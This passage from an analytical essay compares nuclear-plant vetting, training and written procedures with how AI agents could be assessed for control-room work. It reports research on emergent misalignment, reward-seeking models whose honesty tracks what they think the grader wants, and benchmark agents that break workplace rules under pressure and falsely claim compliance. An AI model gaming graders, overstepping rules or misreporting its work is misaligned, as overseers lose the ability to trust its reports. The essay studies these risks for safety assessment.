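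According to the same proposal, 25 to 30% of violations each year are attempts to cheat the tests, usually with a specimen that did not come from the donor's body, such as synthetic urine. The NRC wants to let plants use saliva tests more widely because a collector can watch the donor give the sample. Plants also test the laboratories by sending them disguised specimens with known contents, and these reveal mistakes every year. Developers could check their evaluations of AI models similarly, by including a model with a deliberate defect to see whether the testers notice it.

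An AI agent does not drink or fall ill, so most of these checks do not apply to it. But it can be impaired in other ways. A technician might load the wrong version, or make the model less capable by compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. The plant can detect both with a checksum, a short code calculated from the model's file that almost certainly changes if the file does. Checking it at every start would show that the model is the one the testers approved, which is more than any medical examination can establish about a person.

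A checksum does not cover what the agent has read and done since it started, so it does not protect against self-conditioning. The nearest equivalent to a limit on working hours would therefore be a limit on how long an agent runs before it restarts with a clean record. The restarted agent would need a summary of the plant's condition and recent readings, as an incoming shift does.

### Vetting

A capable, healthy operator might still intend harm or be open to bribery, so US nuclear plants vet anyone who wants to enter their protected areas without an escort. The rule, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56, eCFR), also covers people who could harm safety through a computer, on site or remotely. It requires "high assurance" that all these people are trustworthy and reliable, including that they do not pose an unreasonable risk of sabotage.

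Applicants must consent to the investigation and disclose their history. Investigators confirm each applicant's identity, question employers from the past three years, and check credit history and criminal record. They also speak to people who know the applicant, but not to close family or anyone in the same household. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist gives a standard test for signs of psychological disturbance and must interview every future reactor operator, whatever the test result. Refusing consent or falsifying personal history is enough to exclude an applicant. Otherwise the rule has no fixed list of disqualifying crimes or debts, and a reviewing official weighs all the information.

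After that, colleagues must report worrying behaviour, and workers must report their own arrests. Operators have their criminal and credit records rechecked at least every three years and their psychological assessment repeated at least every five. If these checks are overdue, the plant must withdraw access. The people who collect and judge the information also need vetting. The NRC put more emphasis on trustworthiness after the September 2001 attacks, according to its *Access Authorization*.

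Sabotage is so rare that it is hard to measure how well any of this works. Suppose that one applicant in 10,000 would sabotage a plant, and that vetting catches nine saboteurs in ten but also wrongly excludes one harmless applicant in 20. Out of 10,000 applicants, it would turn away about 500 harmless people and, on average, 0.9 saboteurs. A plant might accept that, but it could not conclude that any particular person it turned away was probably dangerous. The NRC's 2026 proposal would drop repeat credit checks, which the agency found from experience added little to criminal-record updates and reports from colleagues.

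Vetting is still reasonable for people because their past conduct is evidence of how they will behave. Someone who has held jobs and handled money for years has had many real opportunities to cheat, and character usually changes slowly. A person's history is also hard to fake when employers, courts and acquaintances hold separate records.

The nearest counterpart for a model is its provenance: who developed it, from which earlier model and with what data. Combined with a checksum, provenance can identify a model more reliably than documents identify a person. If the developer discloses the training record, it could also be far more complete than a person's biography. But investigators know from long experience what a fraud conviction suggests about a person, while nobody can yet reliably predict a model's behaviour from its training data.

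A record of real use would be closer to an employment history, but it partly starts over with each new version. The NRC's rule covers the previous three years, and developers often replace models much sooner than that. An earlier version's behavior is relevant evidence about its successor, but further training may have changed the trait in question. Developers also have an interest in the result of their own assessments, which is much the same reason investigators avoid family references.

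### Personality tests for people and models

If a model has no useful history, testers might try to measure its disposition directly, for instance with a personality questionnaire. Even for people, these questionnaires predict job performance weakly. The 2022 estimates are 0.21 for conscientiousness and 0.09 for emotional stability. They rise to 0.25 and 0.23 when the questions are about behaviour at work instead of behaviour in general. The large rise for emotional stability suggests that the setting a question refers to matters a great deal.

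Personality questionnaires work for people, to the extent that they do, because the same habits affect both their answers and their conduct. A tidy person, for example, tends to agree with "I keep my desk tidy". A language model has learned from a great deal of text in which conscientious people describe themselves, so it can give consistently conscientious answers whether or not it checks a valve position before acting. Consistent answers, which are good evidence of a trait in people, may therefore show only that the model can keep describing itself as conscientious.

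Before relying on such a test, developers would have to show that scores stay similar when the questions are reworded, and that models with better scores behave better. They could not infer either from human norms. Observing the trait in a setting like the job would be more direct. Testers could give the agent a simulated leak in which skipping a check saves time, or in which an instruction conflicts with a safety rule, and record what it does over many runs. This method is also imperfect, because some models can recognise that they are being tested, but it measures what the agent does instead of how it describes itself.

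### One choice for every copy

A plant that selects people ends up with a varied workforce. Selection tests are imperfect, but their errors differ from person to person and partly cancel out across the group. If a test has a validity of 0.3, 100 operators chosen from the top tenth of scores would almost certainly perform, on average, between 0.3 and 0.7 standard deviations better than the average applicant.

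If the same figures applied to models and the owner chose one from the top tenth, every copy would perform at that model's level, which could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 standard deviations below average to 2.4 above. A test good enough for hiring a hundred people may therefore be much too weak for choosing one model. The owner can compensate by spending the whole testing budget on a single candidate, an amount that would be far too expensive to spend on each person in a workforce.

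Vetting people also depends on operators differing from one another. A dishonest operator works alongside colleagues who probably don't share that person's motive and who have a duty to report what they see. Copies of a model share its dispositions as well as its errors, so a plant that uses one copy to watch another loses much of this protection. People or unrelated software would have to do at least some of the watching.

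Owners can also reduce how much depends on anyone's character. Under the NRC's proposal, a plant could skip psychological assessments if its owner shows that attackers could not cause a serious radioactive release, even if no operator or guard intervened. An owner considering an AI agent could likewise first establish how much damage it could do with the controls it has. An agent that can only recommend which loop to cool is still a danger if it has a bad disposition, because the operator may believe it. If the agent can both start the pump and switch off the alarms, the owner needs much stronger evidence about it or should take one of those controls away from it.

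## Training operators and training models

Plants select people who can probably learn the job. US law requires nuclear plants to use a prescribed method of course design to train them as operators.

### The systematic approach to training

10 CFR 50.120, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires an applicant for an operating licence to have a training programme in place 18 months before loading fuel. The programme must follow a "systems approach to training", which 10 CFR 55.4 defines as having five elements. NRC's *76.95 Training* lists the same five for plants that enrich uranium. For the backup cooling, the five elements might look like this.

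| Element | Application to the backup cooling |
|---|---|
| Analyse the job | Engineers and experienced operators list each step from the alarm to the running pump, and what an operator must know to do it |
| Derive learning objectives that describe performance after training | "Given a coolant leak and working pressure readings, identify the sound loop within five minutes" |
| Design and deliver training based on the objectives | Lessons on how a leak changes pressure and flow, a walk to the valve, then leaks in a simulator |
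| Evaluate whether trainees have mastered the objectives | An instructor times the diagnosis of a leak that the trainee has not met before |
| Revise the training according to performance on the job | Several operators confuse two flow displays at work, so instructors add an exercise on them |

The Department of Energy's *Training Program Handbook* divides much the same method into five phases: analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation. The newer Part 53 rules keep the approach but drop the 18-month deadline. eCFR's *§ 53.830 Training and qualification of commercial nuclear personnel* requires only that the programme start early enough to supply qualified staff.

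The method lets a reviewer trace any step of a credited action to the lesson that taught it and the test that checked it. But it covers only the tasks that the analysts found. For anything else, the plant depends on trainees applying what they learned to situations the lessons didn't cover.

Trainees practise emergencies on a simulator that copies their own plant's control room. They may also operate the real controls if a licensed operator is present and directs them. A licence applicant must have carried out at least five significant control manipulations that change the reactor's power or reactivity, in the plant or on such a simulator. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also told plants to have trainees spend three months on shift as an extra person in the control room. There they learn how a real shift communicates and what its ordinary alarms look like. Hardly any trainee will see a serious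 coolant leak on shift, so their experience of such leaks comes from the simulator.

### How much people transfer, and how much they lose

Flight training provides the best evidence on simulators, because researchers can watch the same student fly the real aircraft afterwards. They often use the transfer effectiveness ratio:

transfer effectiveness ratio = (flying hours needed without the simulator − flying hours needed with it) ÷ hours spent in the simulator

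If students normally need 50 hours in the aircraft, but only 40 after 20 hours in a simulator, each simulator hour replaces half an hour in the aircraft, a ratio of 0.5. Jesse Orlansky and Joseph String reviewed studies of military flight simulators in 1977 and found ratios from −0.4 to 1.9, with a median a little under 0.5. A negative ratio means the simulator taught habits that students had to unlearn. In 1992, Robert Hays and colleagues pooled 26 experiments and found that jet pilots consistently learned better from simulators and aircraft together than from aircraft alone.

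These studies mostly measured ordinary flying. Nobody can run the same experiment on a serious coolant leak, so plant staff have to infer that simulator practice will transfer, partly from how closely the simulator resembles the control room and partly from long experience of how people learn.

Skills also fade without practice. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results on how well people retain skills they don't use. After more than a year without practice, people performed on average 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training, which would put the typical person below about 92% of the original scores. Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

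Studies of airline pilots only partly agree on whether hand-flying skill fades without practice. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Two years later, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested 126 pilots on a manual instrument approach and found worse handling among long-haul pilots, who make few landings. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did.

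Haslbeck and Hoermann's sample was much larger, but both studies are compatible with a skill that declines slowly and remains adequate for most purposes. The loss that Casner and colleagues found is more worrying for a control room. An operator who has not practised responding to a leak for two years can surely still turn the pump's switch, but might be slow to notice that a pressure reading is wrong.

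### What a training record leaves out

A training record shows that someone met certain objectives in certain exercises. The employer infers much more than that, and is usually right, because the trainee already had common sense and ordinary motives before the course.

Suppose an instructor tells a class to skip the 14-minute walk to the valve because the simulator session is short, then starts the pump on the leaking loop to show what that looks like on the displays. The trainees understand why the instructor did these things and apply the lesson accordingly. They don't conclude that the real valve will open without an operator, or become more willing to flood the plant, so examiners don't check for either.

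People sometimes learn the wrong thing. They memorise an examiner's favourite questions, and the negative transfer ratios show that practice can make them worse. But the harm is generally limited to the skill being taught and similar ones. A pilot who has practised in a simulator with badly adjusted controls may land clumsily, but does not become more likely to lie.

### Adjusting weights to raise a score

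A developer trains a language model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The first and longest stage makes the model better at predicting text. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, whether or not the developer intended it.

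In a well-known case, developers rewarded a video-game agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and its training scores could not have shown whether it had learned that or to collect the coin. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such unintended goals in agents trained on more than 100 sequences of tasks, using over 250 unfamiliar environments. They did so because there is still no principled way to predict an agent's goals in a new environment from its training history.

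Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the fine-tuning data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, written in reply to ordinary programming requests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts that the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that it appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions the researchers had selected and in 6%, the fairer estimate, of answers to 48 questions they had registered in advance.

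According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), control models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose, so the insecure code alone cannot have been the cause. One explanation is that the model learns from the examples what kind of person wrote them. Someone who hands over insecure code without a warning is probably careless or malicious, and a model that gets better at imitating such a person will do so on other subjects too. Researchers have found "misaligned persona" features inside models that predict the effect and can switch it on or off.

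If that is right, a model extends a lesson beyond its examples, as a trainee does. But a trainee already has a character and is learning a skill, whereas a model's training examples can apparently change which character it imitates.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models other than GPT-4o. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. In the experiments on persona subspaces, spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects made broad misalignment worse.

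Developers have tried mixing in good examples, adding a further round of good training, and labelling the bad behaviour in the training data as permitted. *Conditional misalignment* finds that after these measures a model may answer ordinary questions properly but still misbehave when something in the context triggers it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can be misaligned in different ways, and therefore tests eight kinds of behaviour separately.

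A plant's owner would never fine-tune an agent on examples of sabotage, but might well use logs from the plant's best operators. Those logs include steps that operators skipped for good reasons nobody wrote down, such as seeing that a valve was already open. It is unknown whether training on these innocent shortcuts has any effect comparable to training on sabotage. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat their graders during reinforcement learning also became misaligned more broadly. This is more worrying because the bad behaviour emerged from the training itself.

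Good behaviour can also generalise. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. According to OpenAI's summary, the improvement extended to situations unlike those in training and persisted when testers tried to undermine it. This suggests that a developer training an agent for a plant could teach caution in general and expect some of it to carry over to the control room. The developer would still need to measure how much carries over by testing the agent on control-room tasks.

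### Traits that spread without a reward

Breeders know the problem of getting more than they selected for. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone in 1959, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats and floppy ears. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning follows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For any trait that one can recognise in a model's output:

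change in the trait's average level = covariance of (trait level, factor by which training multiplies the output's probability)

A trait becomes more common if training makes the outputs that have it more likely, even if the grader never scores the trait.

Suppose a grader scores an agent on how soon it starts the backup pump, and 20% of the agent's attempts skip checking the valve's position. Skipping the check saves a minute, so these attempts score well, and one round of training makes each of them 10% more likely. Their share rises to 22%, so each of the other attempts becomes 2.5% less likely. If both factors stayed the same in every round, more than half of all attempts would skip the check after 12 rounds.

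Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a suggestion from another person, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, or 10%, it learned to ignore them. The equation closely fitted these changes. A person might also learn to rely on a colleague who is usually right, but would probably still notice a wrong answer to an easy sum.

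The equation explains a change between two saved versions of a model but, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, does not forecast a whole training run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes predictions from measurements taken before reinforcement learning begins. Its equation uses how common a behaviour already is and how much better it scores than the alternatives. A related equation, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gain in each part of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The behaviour equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward schemes.

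Plants have no such tool for people. A developer could use it to find a bad incentive before training an agent on it, but only if someone has first thought of the trait to look for. In the cooling example, a developer who didn't think to count skipped valve checks would see only that the pump was starting sooner.

### Learning what the grader wants

A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards, a trait that would raise scores in almost any kind of training. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, the model behaves exactly like one that follows the developer's intentions, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two.

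*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained for capability and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented news articles, memos and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task completed by any means. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

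| Saved version | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader wanted. The researchers also repeated the comparison with trivial choices of programming style, averaging the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the models sided with the grader against users or leadership more often, while their preferences between the other parties changed little.

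To check the method, they trained three versions of another model, each to please a different party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, notes that its results cover coding tasks, where the pressure to satisfy a grader is probably strongest, and that the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The results do not describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released, which had gone through safety training.

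*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) made the same comparison on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. This was a course project, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, but the result is still a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces it.

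Operators also try to guess what their examiners want. But an operator who passed that way still has reasons to keep the fuel cool on a night shift with no examiner present, including wanting to keep the job and living near the plant. Nobody knows what a reward-seeking agent would do once it concluded that no one was grading it. If the grader judged success from the flow display, the agent might also make the display show the correct flow without correcting the flow itself.

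Varying the exercises is the usual way to keep trainees from learning the exercise instead of the job, and the NRC's rules for crew trials do this deliberately. The same approach could backfire for models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

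An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives the reasoning. A trick for diagnosing leaks in one cooling loop helps only with that loop, whereas working out what the grader checks helps in every environment, so each new environment can reinforce it again. The conclusion holds if thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the specific skills do. *Physics of RL* offers this as a hypothesis, and a commenter objects that arithmetic also generalises widely without being a way of seeking reward. Understanding how a plant works would be another general strategy, and a developer would want training to favour it. That probably requires a grader that is hard to satisfy in any other way.

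### What an agent does not forget

Skill loss is much less of a problem for an agent. Its weights stay fixed between uses unless someone changes them, so an agent that handled its first real leak ten years after its tests would still have the same weights. Bainbridge's worry about lost skill would then apply only to the human operator standing by to take over.

The plant will have changed in ten years, however. Operators learn about a new pump or a renamed alarm by working beside it, while an agent has to be told in its instructions or trained again. More training can overwrite older skills, so the owner would have to repeat the earlier tests, as after any update to the model. An operator who attends a half-day course on two confusing displays does not have to be re-examined on every other emergency.

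An agent can also rehearse an emergency far more often than a person can. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than one in 1,000 leaks, testers need about 3,000 realistic runs without a failure. If each run takes half an hour, 100 copies of the agent working in parallel would finish in 15 hours, while an operator who practised one leak a week would need about 58 years.

The simulator's quality matters more with this much rehearsal. A trainee who sees a dozen simulated leaks is unlikely to notice that the water level on the damaged side always updates a second late. But training an agent on thousands of leaks could easily teach it to rely on that delay for its diagnosis, and it would then pass every test on the same simulator. Testers would need leaks that the agent did not see in training, preferably from a second simulator written by other programmers, and recordings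 of real incidents if the plant has them.

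## Written procedures and how closely they are followed

An operator leaves training able to do far more than any one emergency requires. A written procedure narrows that range to a sequence of steps, which engineers can review in advance. They can check that the pump used in step 6 will have power by then, that no step floods a room someone must enter in the next one, and that the sequence fits into the time available. The procedure also gives observers a standard for checking the operator's actions. A supervisor who sees a colleague reach for a valve can check whether that is the next step, which is much easier than judging whether using the valve is a good idea.

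The NRC expects plants to write all their procedures to one standard. A writer's guide sets rules for layout, wording and abbreviations. Each procedure states when it applies, what must be true before it starts, which precautions to take and how to tell whether it has worked. Plants must also make sure a change to one procedure doesn't contradict another, and that the control room has space to lay out a paper copy.

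This helps a safety case only if the procedure works and people follow it, and the evidence on both is mixed.

### Treating symptoms before naming the accident

Until 1979, the emergency procedures at US reactors mostly dealt with particular events. The crew had to decide what had gone wrong, such as a burst steam pipe or a loss of coolant, and then open the procedure for that accident. At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The panel light showed only the signal the valve was receiving, so the crew believed the valve had closed. The falling pressure fit a loss of coolant, but the water level in the tank that controls pressure was rising, which the crew would not have expected in that kind of accident. They concluded that the system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted.

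The NRC then required plants to reanalyse accidents and rewrite their emergency procedures around symptoms. In the version that owners of Westinghouse reactors developed, the crew watches six safety functions, including whether the nuclear reaction has stopped and whether the core has enough cooling. A short decision tree for each function leads from instrument readings to a colour. Red means the crew must leave its current procedure and restore that function. The crew still tries to identify the accident, because a specific procedure usually leads to a better recovery, but the core should get cooling water even if the crew is wrong about the cause.

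With event-based procedures, the invented plant would have one for a leak in each loop, and an operator who picked the wrong one would pump water onto the floor. If the designers had since fitted motors to both valves, a symptom-based procedure could have the operator start the pump on the loop with the higher pressure, then switch to the other loop if the reactor's water level had not risen after three minutes. A wrong diagnosis would use up three of the 30 minutes.

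Crews with such procedures still have to interpret what they see, and half the Halden crews misinterpreted the signs of the burst tube. The procedures also depend on the instruments that display the symptoms. The Halden crews who started feed and bleed late had wrong readings of the water level that should have prompted them to start it.

### Checklists in operating theatres

The best-known evidence that a written list can save lives comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Five years later, David Urbach and colleagues made a similar comparison at 101 hospitals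 in Ontario, covering more than 200,000 operations.

| | Eight hospitals, before → after | Ontario, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a halving.

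Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements at the same time could explain part of their result. They tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%, which seems too small a change to cut deaths by nearly half on its own. Talking through the list may have helped the teams work together better, or the teams may have taken more care because researchers were watching.

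Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, commented that the most likely reason for the poor result was that many teams had not really used it. The study can't confirm this, but a ticked form is weak evidence that anyone stopped to check the patient's name. Ontario also started with far fewer deaths, so there was less room to reduce them.

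### When departing from the procedure helps

Airlines have better data on what crews actually do, because observers can ride in the cockpit. In the late 1990s, Robert Helmreich and colleagues analysed observations from normal flights at three airlines. Deliberate departures from procedure, such as running a checklist from memory, made up 54% of the errors observers recorded. Only 2% of these departures led to another error or put the aircraft in an undesirable state, compared with 69% of errors caused by a lack of skill.

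Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish work as imagined, which a procedure describes, from work as done, and expect the two to always differ. They argue that breaking the rules can be safer than following them in unusual situations. They give the 737 MAX as an example of work that nobody in the cockpit could have imagined beforehand. It is not the best example, because the crew that landed safely used the switches specified in a memorised procedure.

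US Airways Flight 1549 supports their argument better. In January 2009 it hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet, lost nearly all thrust in both engines and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The checklist for a double engine failure assumed an aircraft above 20,000 feet, with far more time, and the crew completed only about a third of it before landing. But the captain had almost immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail. The NTSB found that this kept electrical power and important flight-control protections available, and that the crew would never have reached that step if they had followed the checklist in order.

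Departures from procedure that nobody reviews also cause accidents. In 2014 a Gulfstream jet crashed during take-off at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board. It crashed because the crew had not released a lock that holds the controls still while the aircraft is parked. Moving the controls through their full range, a standard check before take-off, would have revealed that the lock was still on. Recorded data showed that the same two pilots had skipped or shortened this check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs. A business aviation association later examined 143,756 flights and found that crews had skipped or shortened the check on nearly 18% of them.

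The captain of Flight 1549 changed the order of a checklist that did not fit the situation, while the Gulfstream pilots skipped a check in the situation it was meant for. They had skipped it many times before, and nothing had happened to make them stop. A departure that rarely does harm can easily become a habit, so Helmreich's 2% is less reassuring than it looks.

US nuclear regulation tries to allow only useful departures from the rules. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a plant may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if it must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action would obviously be adequate. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first, and the plant must report it to the NRC.

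### Giving the same text to an agent

An AI agent can reread the operator's procedure in full whenever it needs to, and software can log every command it gives without an observer in the cockpit. Several benchmarks now measure how well agents follow such procedures. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives agents the tools and written policies of an airline or a shop, and a language model plays the customer. An agent passes a task if the company's database ends up in the right state. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. When it attempted each shop task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them.

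Agents have since scored close to the maximum on parts of this family of tests. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on a later version about telephone faults, in which the customer can also use tools.

A high score does not always mean that the agent followed the policy. Sometimes the right response is to refuse, for example when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and refusing leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because the others had faults such as answer keys that required the agent to break the policy. The best agent on those 26 tasks was right in 83.1% of runs.

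The policies in these tasks are only a few pages long, whereas a plant's procedures fill shelves. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that scale with a fictional bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The average task requires about 19 of them. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. Some of the agent's tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right page can't use them.

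The best model completed 25.5% of these tasks on a single run, and no model completed more than 13.4% on all four runs. If success were equally likely on every task, a model that passed 25.5% of runs would pass all four only 0.4% of the time. The agents were therefore fairly reliable on some tasks and almost always failed others, much like the invented agent B with its leaks. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* has since reported a best score of 51.3% but gives no figures for repeated runs.

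Agents often fail even when they have the right pages. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score was only 39.7%. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *RuleTrek*, which tested newer models on 240 problems in fields such as tax, procurement and database administration. GPT-6.1-Sol, the best of 11 models, scored 55.3% when it had to find the rules itself and 60.4% when it received them in a checked, organised form. Its scores with the rules supplied ranged from 86% on tax to 25% on databases, so a good average is a poor guide to how an agent would do with a particular plant's procedures.

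### Rules that forbid what someone asks for

Some benchmarks use a procedure to describe the job. *SOP-Bench* (2025) uses procedures that experts based on real industrial practice, and *SOPBench* (2025) also tests whether an agent follows the prescribed steps to reach the result. But many workplace rules limit what employees may do when they are asked for something else. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow such rules in 65 office tasks, each set in a fictional company with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The request is usually short, such as to deal with the day's email, and in several tasks the agent should not do something that someone wants done.

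An agent passes only if it does everything the handbook requires and nothing it forbids. In July 2026, the best of 30 model configurations passed 36.2% of runs. Three models now share the lead at 52.3%, according to *DAYJOB*, the current rankings page from Surge AI, which built the test. In the first round of tests, allowing one missed requirement raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 21.9% to about 46%. The higher figure does little to support a safety case, because the missed requirement was often an approval or a limit on what the agent could touch.

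Panavas and colleagues read the records and found failures that are more informative than the scores. In one task, only two named people can authorise a dismissal, and a vice-president who is not one of them emails an order to dismiss someone at once. In one run, GPT-5.5 looked for written authorisation from the two, found none, and carried out the dismissal anyway. In another task, Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had approved an expense, confused the junior analyst who had incurred it with the company's financial controller, and let the expense through. Gemini 3.5 Flash never opened a laboratory report that was one day too old to use, although the date was in the file's name. It then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

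*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents break rules because they overlook them. It used 97 scenarios in which the agent cannot finish the job without breaking a rule, such as paying a grant that still lacks a second signature. Nobody is available to approve an exception, so the agent has to do what it can, then stop and report. In one version the rule is in a company document, and in another the user states it in the request. The researchers also ran each task with and without pressure to persist. Under pressure, the agent was told to see the job through, and software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

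| Where the rule appears | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In a company document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

These are averages over 12 models with freely available weights. In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. It usually justified breaking the rule by pointing to the user's goal.

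The rate of rule-breaking varied widely between models, so it is not a fixed property of language models. When the rule was in a document and the model was under pressure to persist, gpt-oss-120b broke it in 89.7% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 1.0%. Lee and colleagues did not test the leading proprietary models. They also did not test people, so these figures cannot show whether agents follow procedures less closely than pilots do.

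The pressure resembles the conflict between production and safety that the NRC thinks simulators may fail to reproduce. Testers can reproduce it for an agent by adding a sentence to the instructions. Half of the extra violations came before the software sent any reminders, so the opening instruction alone can have a considerable effect. An owner who tests an agent without that sentence and then adds it for daily work has tested the agent under the wrong conditions.

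Logs are essential because an agent's own account can be as misleading as a ticked checklist. Lee and colleagues examined 178 violations. In its final report, the agent falsely claimed compliance in 60 of them and admitted the violation, with or without an excuse, in 67. The researchers therefore scored violations from the tools' records and the state of the company's systems. In the invented plant, a reviewer should rely on the valve's position and the measured flow, and use the agent's report only to learn the agent's reasons.

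### What the text leaves out, and when to ask

Any procedure relies on its reader to fill gaps. To follow the step "wait until pressure is stable", an operator must know how much the reading normally varies. An operator told to "start the pump" is expected not to do so while a mechanic is working on it. Writers can leave such things out because they know roughly what training and common sense will supply.

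An agent may fill the same gaps well, but the procedure's writer has less reason to expect it to. Writing down every assumption would help at first, but a longer procedure also has more rules to find and apply, which current agents do unreliably. It would probably be better to run the agent through the procedure in a simulator, see where it misreads a step, and rewrite that step, much as writers already do after walking through a procedure with operators.

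A good operator asks when the written procedure doesn't settle what to do. AI agents are poor at recognising when to ask. Shi and colleagues observed that some models commit early to one guess about what the customer wants, or search aimlessly, when one question would resolve it. CAR-bench, a test of assistants for drivers, includes ambiguous requests that the assistant has to clarify before acting. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs on 80% of ordinary tasks but only 46% of ambiguous ones.

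Designers can relieve the agent of some of this judgement by writing into the procedure when it must stop. In the plant, one condition could be that the two loops' pressure readings differ by less than the instruments' margin of error. Testing whether the agent stops there is much easier than testing whether it can detect its own confusion. The tester should also check that the agent continues when the difference exceeds that margin, since an agent that always stops would pass the first test. For this reason, Lee and colleagues included a version of each task without the rule.

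Stopping is the safe choice in most of the office tasks, because a late payment does little harm, but during a coolant leak the fuel will overheat if nobody acts. An agent that stops during an emergency procedure therefore needs to do something useful while it waits. If the valves are operated by hand, the agent could call the operator and send a colleague towards each of the two valves. Sending them early saves minutes, and either colleague can turn back if not needed.

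### Instructions and other text

An agent also has to decide whose words count as instructions. In another of the handbook tasks, a colleague called Nicole emails a change to the rules she wrote, and the agent should follow it.

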